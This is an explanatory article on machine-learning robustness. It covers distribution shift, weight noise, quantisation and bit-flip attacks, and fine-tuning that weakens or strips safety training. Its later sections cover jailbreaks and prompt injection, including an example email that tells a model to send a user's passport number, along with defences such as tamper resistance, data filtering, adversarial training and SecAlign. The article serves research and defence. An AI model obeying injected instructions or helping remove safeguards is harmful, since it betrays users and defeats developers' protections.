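*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) showed that IRM can fail on data in which some features keep their relation to the label and others vary by environment. In the linear case, IRM finds the right rule only if there are more training environments than varying features. In the non-linear case, a model can look almost perfectly invariant in training but behave like an ordinarily trained model in a sufficiently different environment. If the varying features' relation to the label reverses there,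 the model's accuracy can be close to zero.

Training environments usually reveal only some of the ways the world can change. In *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025) calculate, for a linear model, the best worst-case result that any method could guarantee from such partial evidence. Existing methods fell short of it, and on real gene-expression data they did worse as more test data came from unseen conditions. Work on IRM continues, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) applies it to shortcuts in text. But a developer with two or three sources has little reason to expect IRM to beat well-tuned ordinary training.

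### Turning sunny scenes snowy

Sometimes a developer knows what will change but has few labelled examples of it. A carmaker, for example, may have labelled pictures of road signs from summer and many unlabelled ones from winter. Alexander Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, develops a method for this case that first learns what the change looks like and then trains the model to handle it.

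The first step is to train an image generator on pictures from both conditions. They needn't show the same scenes, because the generator learns to keep a picture's content and swap its style. The result is a function G(x, δ) that redraws photograph x under conditions δ, for example with more or less snow. The classifier's training then has the same form as adversarial training:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(\theta,G(x,\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

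Here Δ is the range of conditions instead of the per-pixel budget. The program can search for the worst δ with gradient steps, or draw several values at random and train on the one with the highest loss.

The thesis applies learned transformations to traffic signs, tissue slides and satellite images. An earlier paper, *Model-Based Domain Generalization* (Robey, Pappas and Hassani, 2021), reported gains of up to 30 percentage points over previous methods. These gains depend on the strong assumption that a generator can reproduce the change in images without altering the correct label. Where that holds, the method has a large advantage over IRM, which has to infer what varies. The generator can also paint snow over the number on a speed-limit sign, which trains the classifier to guess, and it can't produce a kind of weather that was missing from its training images.

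### Broad pretraining and effective robustness

The largest gains on shifted images came from more varied data. In 2021, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They trained one network for images and one for text on 400 million captioned pictures from the web, so that each picture's features matched its own caption's features better than those of other captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a cow" and picks the closest. It needs no training on ImageNet's labelled images.

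Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier that had exactly the same accuracy on the ordinary test:

| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| Rebuilt ImageNet test | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other depictions) | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and settings) | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |
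| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row flatters CLIP, because the makers of ImageNet-A picked photographs that a similar ResNet had got wrong.

Equal scores on the ordinary test made this comparison easy. Usually the more robust model is also more accurate in general, and some of its success on sketches is what anyone would expect from a better classifier. Taori and colleagues separated the two effects in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They plotted accuracy on shifted images against ordinary accuracy for many standard models and fitted a line, after converting each accuracy a to ln(a/(1 − a)), which makes the relation nearly straight. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

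$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big)$$

where β is the accuracy that the line predicts. Suppose the line predicts 38% on drawings for a model with 76% ordinary accuracy and 52% for one with 85%. A new model that scores 85% and 52% has gained 14 points on drawings and has no effective robustness. With the same line, CLIP's 88.9% would mean an effective robustness of about 51 points. Among the 204 models that Taori and colleagues tested, most techniques for robustness gave little or none on natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data.

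### Has CLIP met a real shift?

A drawing of a dog is unfamiliar to a model trained only on photographs, but models trained on web images see many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) reports that at least 7.9% of a public collection of 200 million web images, or about 16 million, were drawings, paintings or similar depictions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet. The collection is of the kind used to train such models. An earlier study had removed images that closely resembled the test sets and found that CLIP still did well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were depictions, so CLIP had still seen many sketches, though not ones that closely resembled the test images.

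Mayilvahanan and colleagues then trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs alone, and it did much worse on depictions. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) quotes the finding that its performance fell to about the level of ImageNet models. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that web-scale training creates only the illusion of handling unfamiliar domains.

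The experiments by Kempf and colleagues support a less severe conclusion. They trained small CLIP models on photographs plus chosen styles, such as paintings and clip art, and kept the amount of data about the same. All the models then had to recognise the same sketches:

| Training images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
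| Other styles, and sketches of some other possible answers | 28.1% |
| Other styles, and sketches of unrelated objects | 36.9% |
| Other styles, and sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

Variety helped even with a style the model had never seen, bringing a little over two fifths of the gain that came from including sketches of the tested objects themselves. The third row is odd because training on some sketches gave slightly worse results than training on none. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model was taking a shortcut. If only cats and cars appear as sketches in training, a model can learn that any sketch is a cat or a car. Adding sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers removed that shortcut, and accuracy rose. Even varied training failed on a set of very crude line drawings.

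Part of CLIP's robustness is therefore real generalisation, but a larger part seems to come from similar images in its training data. The difference hardly matters to someone who only needs the model to recognise sketches. However, CLIP's results on sketches are weak evidence of how well it will handle images that are rare on the web, such as those from a new medical scanner.

### Robots trained in simulation

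Robots need varied experience too, and collecting it with real machines is slow. Developers therefore often train them in simulation, where the physics and images never exactly match reality. Domain randomisation addresses this mismatch by choosing new random values for properties such as friction, object weight, lighting, colour and camera position at the start of each practice run. A controller that works across all these variations may also work in the real world, as if it were another variation.

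OpenAI measured the effect in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018). The researchers trained a controller entirely in simulation to turn a block to requested positions with a five-fingered robot hand. They counted how many positions in a row the real hand reached before it dropped the block or ran out of time, up to a limit of 50. The median was 13 with all the randomisation, 2 without the random physics, and 0 with no randomisation. Results varied widely between trials, but the comparison shows that the randomisation made the transfer to the real hand possible. Learning with the randomisation took about 100 years of simulated experience, compared with about three years without it.

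Somebody has to choose the ranges, and they have to be wide enough to include the real values. But very wide ranges can make the task so hard that the controller learns a cautious compromise that does nothing well.

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. They start from models pretrained on web images and text, but they can still fail when the camera moves. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, in seven ways: the layout of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting position, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and sensor noise. Modest changes cut success rates from 95% to below 30%. Models were most sensitive to changes in the camera's viewpoint and the robot's starting position, and less sensitive to new lighting and backgrounds.

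Rewording the instructions had little effect because, as further tests showed, the models tended to ignore them altogether. In the training data, the scene alone is usually enough to identify the task, so relying on it is another shortcut. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) changed the objects, starting states, instructions and surroundings, and reported that models' success rates fell from more than 90% on the standard tasks to zero. Both studies used simulated robots and the models of 2025, so their figures are a poor guide to the success rates of today's robots. The studies do show that a model can score highly on LIBERO by memorising its scenes.

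### Adapting during use

A model can also adjust after it is deployed in the new setting, where unlabelled inputs are plentiful. One simple method updates the averages that many networks use to rescale their internal signals. If fog makes every picture paler, the averages stored during training are wrong, and recomputing them from recent pictures corrects much of the error.

Tent, a method published in 2021, goes further and changes a few weights to make the network's predictions more confident. It does this by minimising their entropy, which is highest when all the classes are equally likely. A prediction of 60% "stop" and 40% "give way" has an entropy of 0.67, and one of 90% and 10% has an entropy of 0.33. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, Tent reduced a network's error from 59.5% to 44.0% without using any labels.

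However, a network can become more certain without becoming more accurate. If it gives the wrong sign the highest probability, the update strengthens the mistake. The formula also doesn't prevent the network from labelling every image "stop" with complete confidence, since that gives an entropy of zero. The order of the inputs can cause problems too. On a long motorway, a car's camera records mostly speed limit signs, so averages taken from those pictures reflect the type of sign as much as the weather.

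In *RDumb* (2023), Press and colleagues tested adaptation over long periods, using corruptions that kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted, including some designed to avoid such a collapse. Restoring the original weights at regular intervals worked as well as the best methods or better.

Developers can instead adapt a model before release if they have unlabelled pictures from the new setting. The classic methods make the features of old and new pictures statistically similar. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) found that some of these methods did worse than ordinary training on data with strong shortcuts, including a version of Waterbirds. They can match pictures by background, such as forest, as easily as by bird. The paper's own method trains the model for the worst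 of several plausible versions of the new setting. It reports a gain over ordinary training of 38.9% on Waterbirds but only 6.6% on coloured digits.

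## How can a model keep working when its own weights are altered?

The weights a network runs on often differ from the ones training produced. Rounding, fine-tuning and memory faults can all change them, as can attackers who flip chosen bits in memory. Analogue chips store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, which introduces some error.

Rounding and analogue noise change almost every weight a little. A flipped bit changes one weight, sometimes by a large amount, and fine-tuning changes many weights together to fit the new data. So a network that withstands one of these changes may fail under another.

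### Adding noise to the weights

The simplest preparation is to add noise to the weights during training. At each step the program adds a random number to every weight, computes the gradient with the noisy weights, and uses it to update the original ones. If L(θ) is the average loss on the training examples, this training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon)\big]\;\approx\;L(\theta)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_j\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_j^2}$$

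The approximation holds when the noise on each weight has a small standard deviation σ. The second derivatives measure curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises on either side of the current weights. Suppose one setting of a weight gives a loss of 0.10 with a curvature of 100, and another gives 0.15 with a curvature of 10. Ordinary training favors the first. With σ = 0.05, the average losses are about 0.23 and 0.16, so noisy training favors the second.

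Research on this kind of robustness goes back at least to the 1990s, according to *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2022). Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, measured how much noise training helps on CIFAR-100, using a ResNet-18. They scaled the noise to the largest weight in each filter, because an analogue chip has to fit all the weights into a fixed range of conductance. A network therefore can't escape the noise by making all its weights bigger. Each noisy result is an average over ten draws of the noise and three trained networks:

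| Noise in training | No noise in use | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 77.2% | 56.2% | 47.1% |
| 0.02 | 78.9% | 77.6% | 67.1% | 50.1% |
| 0.05 | 78.7% | 77.7% | 70.4% | 56.6% |
| 0.07 | 77.2% | 76.3% | 70.5% | 59.4% |
| 0.08 | 77.1% | 76.2% | 71.0% | 61.4% |

Training with noise of 0.08 lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points on perfect hardware and raised it by 14 at the highest noise level. The researchers chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on noisy test images, so all the accuracy figures measured with noise are probably a little too high.

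### Why train with more noise than the chip will have?

Engineers usually match the training noise to the noise they expect in use. In these tests, training with somewhat more noise than that always worked at least as well. The gain in accuracy was negligible at a test noise of 0.02 and about 2 points at 0.07, where accuracy also varied by almost 3 points between draws of the noise.

Jacobson and colleagues explain the gain with an upper limit on the loss on new images:

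$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_{\text{test}}}\big[L_{\text{new}}(\theta+\epsilon)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_{\text{train}}}\big[L(\theta+\epsilon)\big]+h\!\left(\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}\right)$$

As training noise grows, the training loss rises but the last term shrinks, because the function h rises with its input. With invented numbers, matched noise might give 0.20 + 0.50 = 0.70 and stronger noise 0.28 + 0.35 = 0.63. The theorem assumes small noise and a loss that curves upwards on average. Lowering the limit also doesn't guarantee a lower loss, so the experiments are better evidence. On Tiny-ImageNet, another set of small photographs, the network trained with noise of 0.08 had the highest training loss of those compared, yet it did best on new images at every noise level. Matching the noise gave the best fit to the training images, but much of that fit didn't carry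 over to new ones.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Random noise seldom points in the worst direction, as earlier sections showed for images. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for the worst direction among the weights. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, set the goal as a low value of

$$\max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert_2\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

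where ρ is the largest distance the weights may move. Each update has two steps. The program first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights:

$$\hat\epsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L(\theta)\rVert_2},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\theta+\hat\epsilon)$$

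This takes two gradient computations instead of one, so each update costs about twice as much.

SAM avoids steep, narrow valleys in the loss because it cannot stay near the bottom of one, as an example with a single weight shows. Suppose the weight is 0.01 above its best value, the curvature is 100 and the learning rate is 0.01. The ordinary gradient is 1, so one step of ordinary gradient descent takes the weight exactly to the bottom. SAM with ρ = 0.05 instead computes the gradient at 0.06 above the best value, where it is 6, and the step moves the weight to 0.05 below the best value. The next step moves it to 0.05 above, and it keeps alternating between the two. In a wider valley, with a curvature of 10, SAM settles to within about 0.003 of the bottom.

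Foret and colleagues designed SAM to improve accuracy on new images, not to help models tolerate faulty chips. On CIFAR-10, one network had an error of 2.2% with ordinary training and 1.6% with SAM, even though ordinary training ran for twice as many epochs.

For noisy weights, SAM has an advantage only when the noise is weak. Jacobson and colleagues compared the best setting of each method, first with a constant strength and then with one that rose from zero during training:

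| Training method | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.05 | Noise 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, constant | 77.7% | 76.3% | 71.0% | 61.4% |
| Random noise, rising | 78.3% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 65.3% |
| SAM, constant | 79.1% | 76.8% | 66.5% | 53.6% |
| SAM, rising | 79.5% | 77.1% | 68.1% | 60.2% |

Strong test noise requires a large ρ, but a large ρ can stall training by quickly driving the weights into a flat region where the loss is still high and the gradients are tiny. With ρ fixed at 0.8, accuracy at a noise level of 0.07 was 19.0%, compared with 47.1% for the network trained without protection. Increasing ρ gradually at the start of training avoids much of this problem, because the weights can reach a region of low loss before the disturbance becomes large. This raised the best value of ρ from 0.3 to 1.0.

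The same pattern appeared in simulations of two real types of analogue memory. On a kind of flash memory with small errors, SAM reached 80.3%, ordinary training 79.3% and random noise 79.0%. On resistive memory, with errors about ten times as large, random noise reached 74.0%, SAM 68.4% and ordinary training 65.6%.

Earlier noise training usually relied on measurements from the particular chip and often reduced accuracy, according to *SAMSON* (2022). Exact measurements may help only slightly, though. When Jacobson and colleagues tested networks under noise with more extreme values than a bell curve, training on that exact noise worked only marginally better than training on bell-curve noise.

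### Training that simulates rounding

Rounding, which engineers call quantisation, is the most common change of all, and the developer knows in advance exactly how it works. If s is the gap between permitted values, the rounded weight is

$$Q(w)=s\cdot\mathrm{round}(w/s)$$

Suppose the weights in a layer run from −0.7 to 0.7. Four bits can store the whole numbers from −7 to 7, so the step size s is 0.1. A weight of 0.37 is 3.7 steps, which rounds to 4, and the network uses 0.4. With two bits and the whole numbers −1, 0 and 1, s is 0.7, and the same weight becomes 0.7, almost double its original value.

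Quantisation-aware training lets the network adjust to rounding errors. The program keeps a precise copy of each weight but rounds it whenever it runs the network. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the program ignores the rounding when computing gradients and applies the update to the precise copy. Suppose the program rounds weights to one decimal place and each update lowers a weight by 0.01. After three updates, the precise copy has gone from 0.37 to 0.34, and the rounded weight has dropped from 0.4 to 0.3. Without the precise copy, the weight would round back to 0.4 after every update. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) describes the usual arrangement for language models, in which the program rounds the weights and the internal signals but keeps the gradients precise. After training, the developer keeps only the rounded weights.

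Many developers skip this step and just round the finished model. *QUASAR* (2026) reports that this is becoming less effective on newer models, because small errors can accumulate when a model reasons at length. Very coarse rounding does much more damage. In *Recover-LoRA for Aggressive Quantization* (2026), rounding some of the layers of Qwen3-4B to two bits cut its score on a short mathematics test from 56.3% to 1.5%, even though the other layers kept 16 bits. A small set of added weights was then trained to make the rounded model imitate the original, using text that the model itself had written. This recovered much of the lost accuracy overall, but mathematics may need further training of its own.

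The results are better at four bits. *Attn-QAT* (2026) rounded the attention computation, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. Training with the rounding in place brought Qwen3-14B almost back to its original scores. A model with 70 billion weights still fell short of its original scores, which the researchers blamed mainly on too little training.

*Quantization-Aware Healing* (2026) reports a four-bit model that generally beat its 16-bit source. But only the four-bit model had an extra round of training, in which it learned to match a larger model's probabilities. The comparison therefore shows that a rounded model can be as good as its source, but it doesn't show that rounding improves a model.

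### When a single bit flips

Rounding changes a weight by at most half a step, but a flipped bit can change it by much more. Computers often store a rounded weight as an eight-bit whole number from −128 to 127. The number 3 is 00000011. Flipping the last bit turns it into 2, while flipping the first turns it into −125. If a step is 0.01, the weight changes from 0.03 to 0.02 in the first case and to −1.25 in the second.

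Random bit flips are usually harmless because most bits matter little and many weights in a large network do similar work. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) tested this on OPT-125M, a small language model, at an error rate of three in 10,000 bits. In most of the 500 trials, the model predicted text about as well as before. In 26 trials, its perplexity rose above 100, which the researchers counted as catastrophic failure, and in the worst it reached 6,442. They traced some of these failures to a single bit.

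An attacker who can choose which bits to flip in a model's weights can ruin its accuracy with very few flips. *BitFlipScope* (2025) reviews an attack that reduced a ResNet-18 from 69.8% accuracy to 0.1% with 13 flips, and another that needed between 2 and 24 flips on 11 designs. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights fell from 67.3% accuracy to zero after three flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy in several language models after a single flip. These figures are for unprotected networks and assume an attacker who knows the weights and can access the memory that holds them. That is much harder than sending a model an altered photograph.

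Training with weight noise prepares a network poorly for such an attack, because it teaches the network to tolerate many small errors, whereas the attack changes one weight by many times its normal size. Limiting the size of the weights during training can help, because it forces the network to rely on more of them. Outside training, error-correcting memory repairs isolated flips automatically, and *BitFlipScope* proposes a way to locate damaged weights and restore the model.

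### Harmless data can weaken safety training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but customers who later fine-tune the weights for other purposes can unintentionally weaken that training. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and gave it 330 harmful requests. The share of answers that received the worst harm rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Mixing 500 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data limited the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure to 19.7%.

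Those models are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 versions of eight chat models, each fine-tuned only on harmless data. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instructions did the most damage. Llama-3.1-8B's share rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after training on general or coding instructions, but stayed below 1.5% after training on school mathematics or medical exam questions. The same mathematics problems raised OLMo-2-13B's share by 23 to 35 points, however, so the type of data does not reliably predict the effect. In four of 40 combinations of model and data, changing only the random seed changed whether the rise passed 10 points.

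Cao and colleagues found that models that refused less after fine-tuning still carried the information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, but less of it reached the point where the answer starts. They trained a simple classifier on each original model's internal signals and applied it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly in all 138 versions. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models that refused less, compared with 87% in the others. This doesn't fully explain the drop in refusals, because the classifier can't show whether a model uses the information it detects.

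The result fits one explanation listed in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), which is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. Other explanations are that the effects of safety training depend on a small share of the weights, or that the model reverts toward its pretrained behavior because pretraining has a much larger influence. Whatever the cause, a customer can't assume that a model's safety test results still apply after fine-tuning.

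### Training against tampering

Accidental damage is only part of the problem for open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extended adversarial training to this threat. Their method, TAR, looks for weights that satisfy

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

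Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after someone has fine-tuned the model to remove a safeguard. The program simulates a short attack and measures how much of the safeguard remains. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would weaken the safeguard less. The second term preserves the model's ordinary abilities, and the two λ's set the balance between the terms.

When L_TR simply maximised the attacker's loss, the model learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker then quickly recovered. Using L_TR to reward the model for being uncertain about the restricted subject worked throughout the simulated attack.

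They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with multiple-choice questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge without containing any. Guessing gives 25%. The scores after tampering are averages over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks:

| Subject | Original model | Best earlier method, after tampering | TAR, after tampering | General knowledge, original and TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
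| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

Most of the attacks ran for 500 steps. TAR was less reliable against kinds of fine-tuning it had not been trained against, much as adversarially trained image classifiers are less reliable against new kinds of change. It also did much less to preserve refusals. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

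Independent testing showed that the protection was weaker than the original tests had suggested, as had happened with defences for image classifiers. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had special defences, and searched for effective settings for each attack. The attacks made every model much more likely to give harmful answers while preserving at least 90% of its score on a general test. TAR reduced the worst result somewhat, but the published TAR model scored only about 18% on that test before any tampering, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format.

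### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The stricter version removed all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The milder version passed some of them to a second program, which kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

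The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on related scientific text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words), more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid a leading safeguard added after training.

The filtered models could still answer the questions when the text given to them included the missing facts, as it might if they could search the web. Adding a safeguard after training helped prevent this, but no combination of filtering and safeguards worked when the researchers both fine-tuned a model and supplied the facts. The test questions measure related knowledge, not the ability to cause harm.

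Filtering may work better if training also pushes the model away from the unwanted subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried this in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless substitute. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about 1 billion weights then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone.

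That is a twentyfold improvement, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to train the model. This figure also can't be compared directly with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because predicting medical text is a different task from answering questions about particular facts. A model may regain the style and vocabulary of a subject long before it regains those facts.

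Filtering also takes knowledge away from legitimate users. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that a developer could restore that knowledge for them through further training at a reasonable cost, while doing so would still be expensive for an outsider. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes an alternative that confines the sensitive knowledge to a small set of weights during training. The developer can then delete those weights from the public model and keep them in a version for trusted users.

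## Can language models be trained to behave well on inputs no one foresaw?

Chat models, like image classifiers, receive hostile and unfamiliar inputs. A language model reads a text, called a prompt, and writes a reply one token at a time. Its developers train it to refuse some requests and carry out others, but they can't anticipate everything people will type.

Attacks through the prompt take two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developers trained the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but someone else has hidden instructions in a text that the model reads for the user. For example, a user may ask for a summary of an email that contains a line telling the model to send the user's passport number to a stranger. Agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser, are the most exposed. The security organisation OWASP listed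 prompt injection as the top threat to agents from 2023 to 2026 (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025, *Meta-SecAlign*).

### What makes text different

Research on images has a standard perturbation budget, such as 8 steps per colour value, but text has no agreed equivalent. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewording can preserve it, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether the right reply has changed. Jailbreakers also don't need to make their prompts look ordinary. Without a clear set of permitted changes, robust risk is not clearly defined.

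The right reply to a prompt injection is easier to define than the right reply to a jailbreak, because it is usually the one the model would have given without the injected text. For a jailbreak, somebody has to judge how much help is acceptable.

Text also changes in whole tokens, whereas a program can make a pixel slightly brighter and follow the gradient. With text, the gradient can only help it choose which replacements to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ ways to write an ending of ten tokens, and finding attacks to train on is slow because testing each ending means running the model again.

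Chat models' replies are also harder to grade than an image classifier's answers, which are right or wrong, because a reply can sound helpful but contain nothing useful. Researchers often ask another language model to judge the replies. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues checked such a judge by hand in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks it had counted as successful had failed. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of prompts on which an attack works. Researchers often count only prompts that the model handled properly before the attack, so that they don't mistake weak ability for weak robustness.

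### Training on the attacks that work

The basic training loop resembles adversarial training for images. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI, used a simple version:

1. The program attacks a random sample of training texts, using the current model as the target. It adds 200 altered texts, with their correct labels, to a pool.
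2. It draws 1,000 texts from the pool and from the unaltered training set.
3. It fine-tunes the model on those texts, saves the weights and starts the next round.

Afterwards the researchers attack the saved models on texts outside the training set. For a chat model, the reply the developer wants, such as a refusal, replaces the label. The pool lets the program reuse attacks that took a lot of computation to find.

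To avoid the grading problem, the researchers mostly used language models as classifiers, for tasks such as recognising spam or telling whether a film review was positive. The models had between 7.6 million and 14 billion weights. The main attack, called GCG, added ten tokens to the end of a text and used gradients to improve them. On several tasks, five rounds of training cut the attack's success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on unaltered texts usually stayed the same or improved.

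The protection carried over to a weaker attack that also added its tokens at the end. When the researchers moved the added tokens to 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection, while small ones improved slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came first, no model was reliably protected. The models had apparently learned something about where attacks appear as well as what they look like, so a developer who tests only attacks at the end of a text would overestimate the models' robustness.

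### Perturbing activations instead of words

A language model turns each prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass from layer to layer. Unlike words, these numbers can change by tiny amounts. Latent adversarial training attacks them directly, so it can again use projected gradient descent, the search method from image research, with a fixed limit on how much the numbers can change.

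Sheshadri and colleagues start with a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful reply ỹ. If f is the part of the model that produces the activations and g the part that turns them into a reply, the attacker looks for

$$\hat\delta=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\tilde y\big)$$

This change to the activations makes the harmful reply as likely as possible. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the refusal while the change is still in place:

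$$\min_\theta L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\hat\delta),y\big)$$

The researchers perturbed four layers at once. They perturbed only the prompt positions, because the attack is optimised for one reply and the model is trained to give another. They also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the model's normal behaviour. No one knows which value of ε corresponds to a real prompt, so they tried several and chose one.

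The idea behind the method is that fine-tuning tends to suppress an unwanted ability without removing it. If the ability is still in the network, an attack on the activations may bring it out even when nobody has found the words that would do so. For Llama-3-8B, the researchers compared ordinary refusal training with a version that also perturbed activations and the numbers that represent the input tokens:

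| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success: direct requests | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Attack success: PAIR (automatic rewording) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack success: attacker starts the reply | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Attack success: GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| General knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

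Refusal training alone stopped the model from complying with the direct requests but left it more vulnerable to reworded ones. The perturbations made every kind of attack less successful, but lowered the knowledge test score by about 2.5 points. The researchers could still find jailbreaks by hand, with some difficulty.

A model can also resist attacks by refusing too many harmless requests. To measure this, the researchers used harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones. The older Llama-2-7B answered 97.6% of them before training, 93.6% after refusal training and 96.2% after refusal training with perturbations. Training on GCG text attacks instead left it answering 93.8%. That method also needed more than 700 times as many passes through the network as training with perturbations, mostly because it searches for words instead of taking gradient steps on numbers.

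### Teaching a model to ignore injected instructions

For prompt injection, the developer can write training examples without deciding what counts as harmful. SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues set out to improve, builds each example from two ordinary tasks. The first supplies the user's instruction and some data, such as a request for a recipe and the word "omelette". SecAlign then inserts the second task's instruction, such as a question about the history of yoga, into the data. The model is trained to give the recipe rather than answer the question about yoga.

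The model reads the trusted instruction and the untrusted data in separately marked parts of its input. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, whose loss is

$$L=-\ln\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln r_w-\ln r_l)\big)$$

Here r_w is the model's current probability of giving the wanted reply divided by its probability before training, and r_l is the same ratio for the unwanted reply. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the wanted reply and cuts that of the unwanted one to a tenth, the loss with β = 1 falls to about 0.05.

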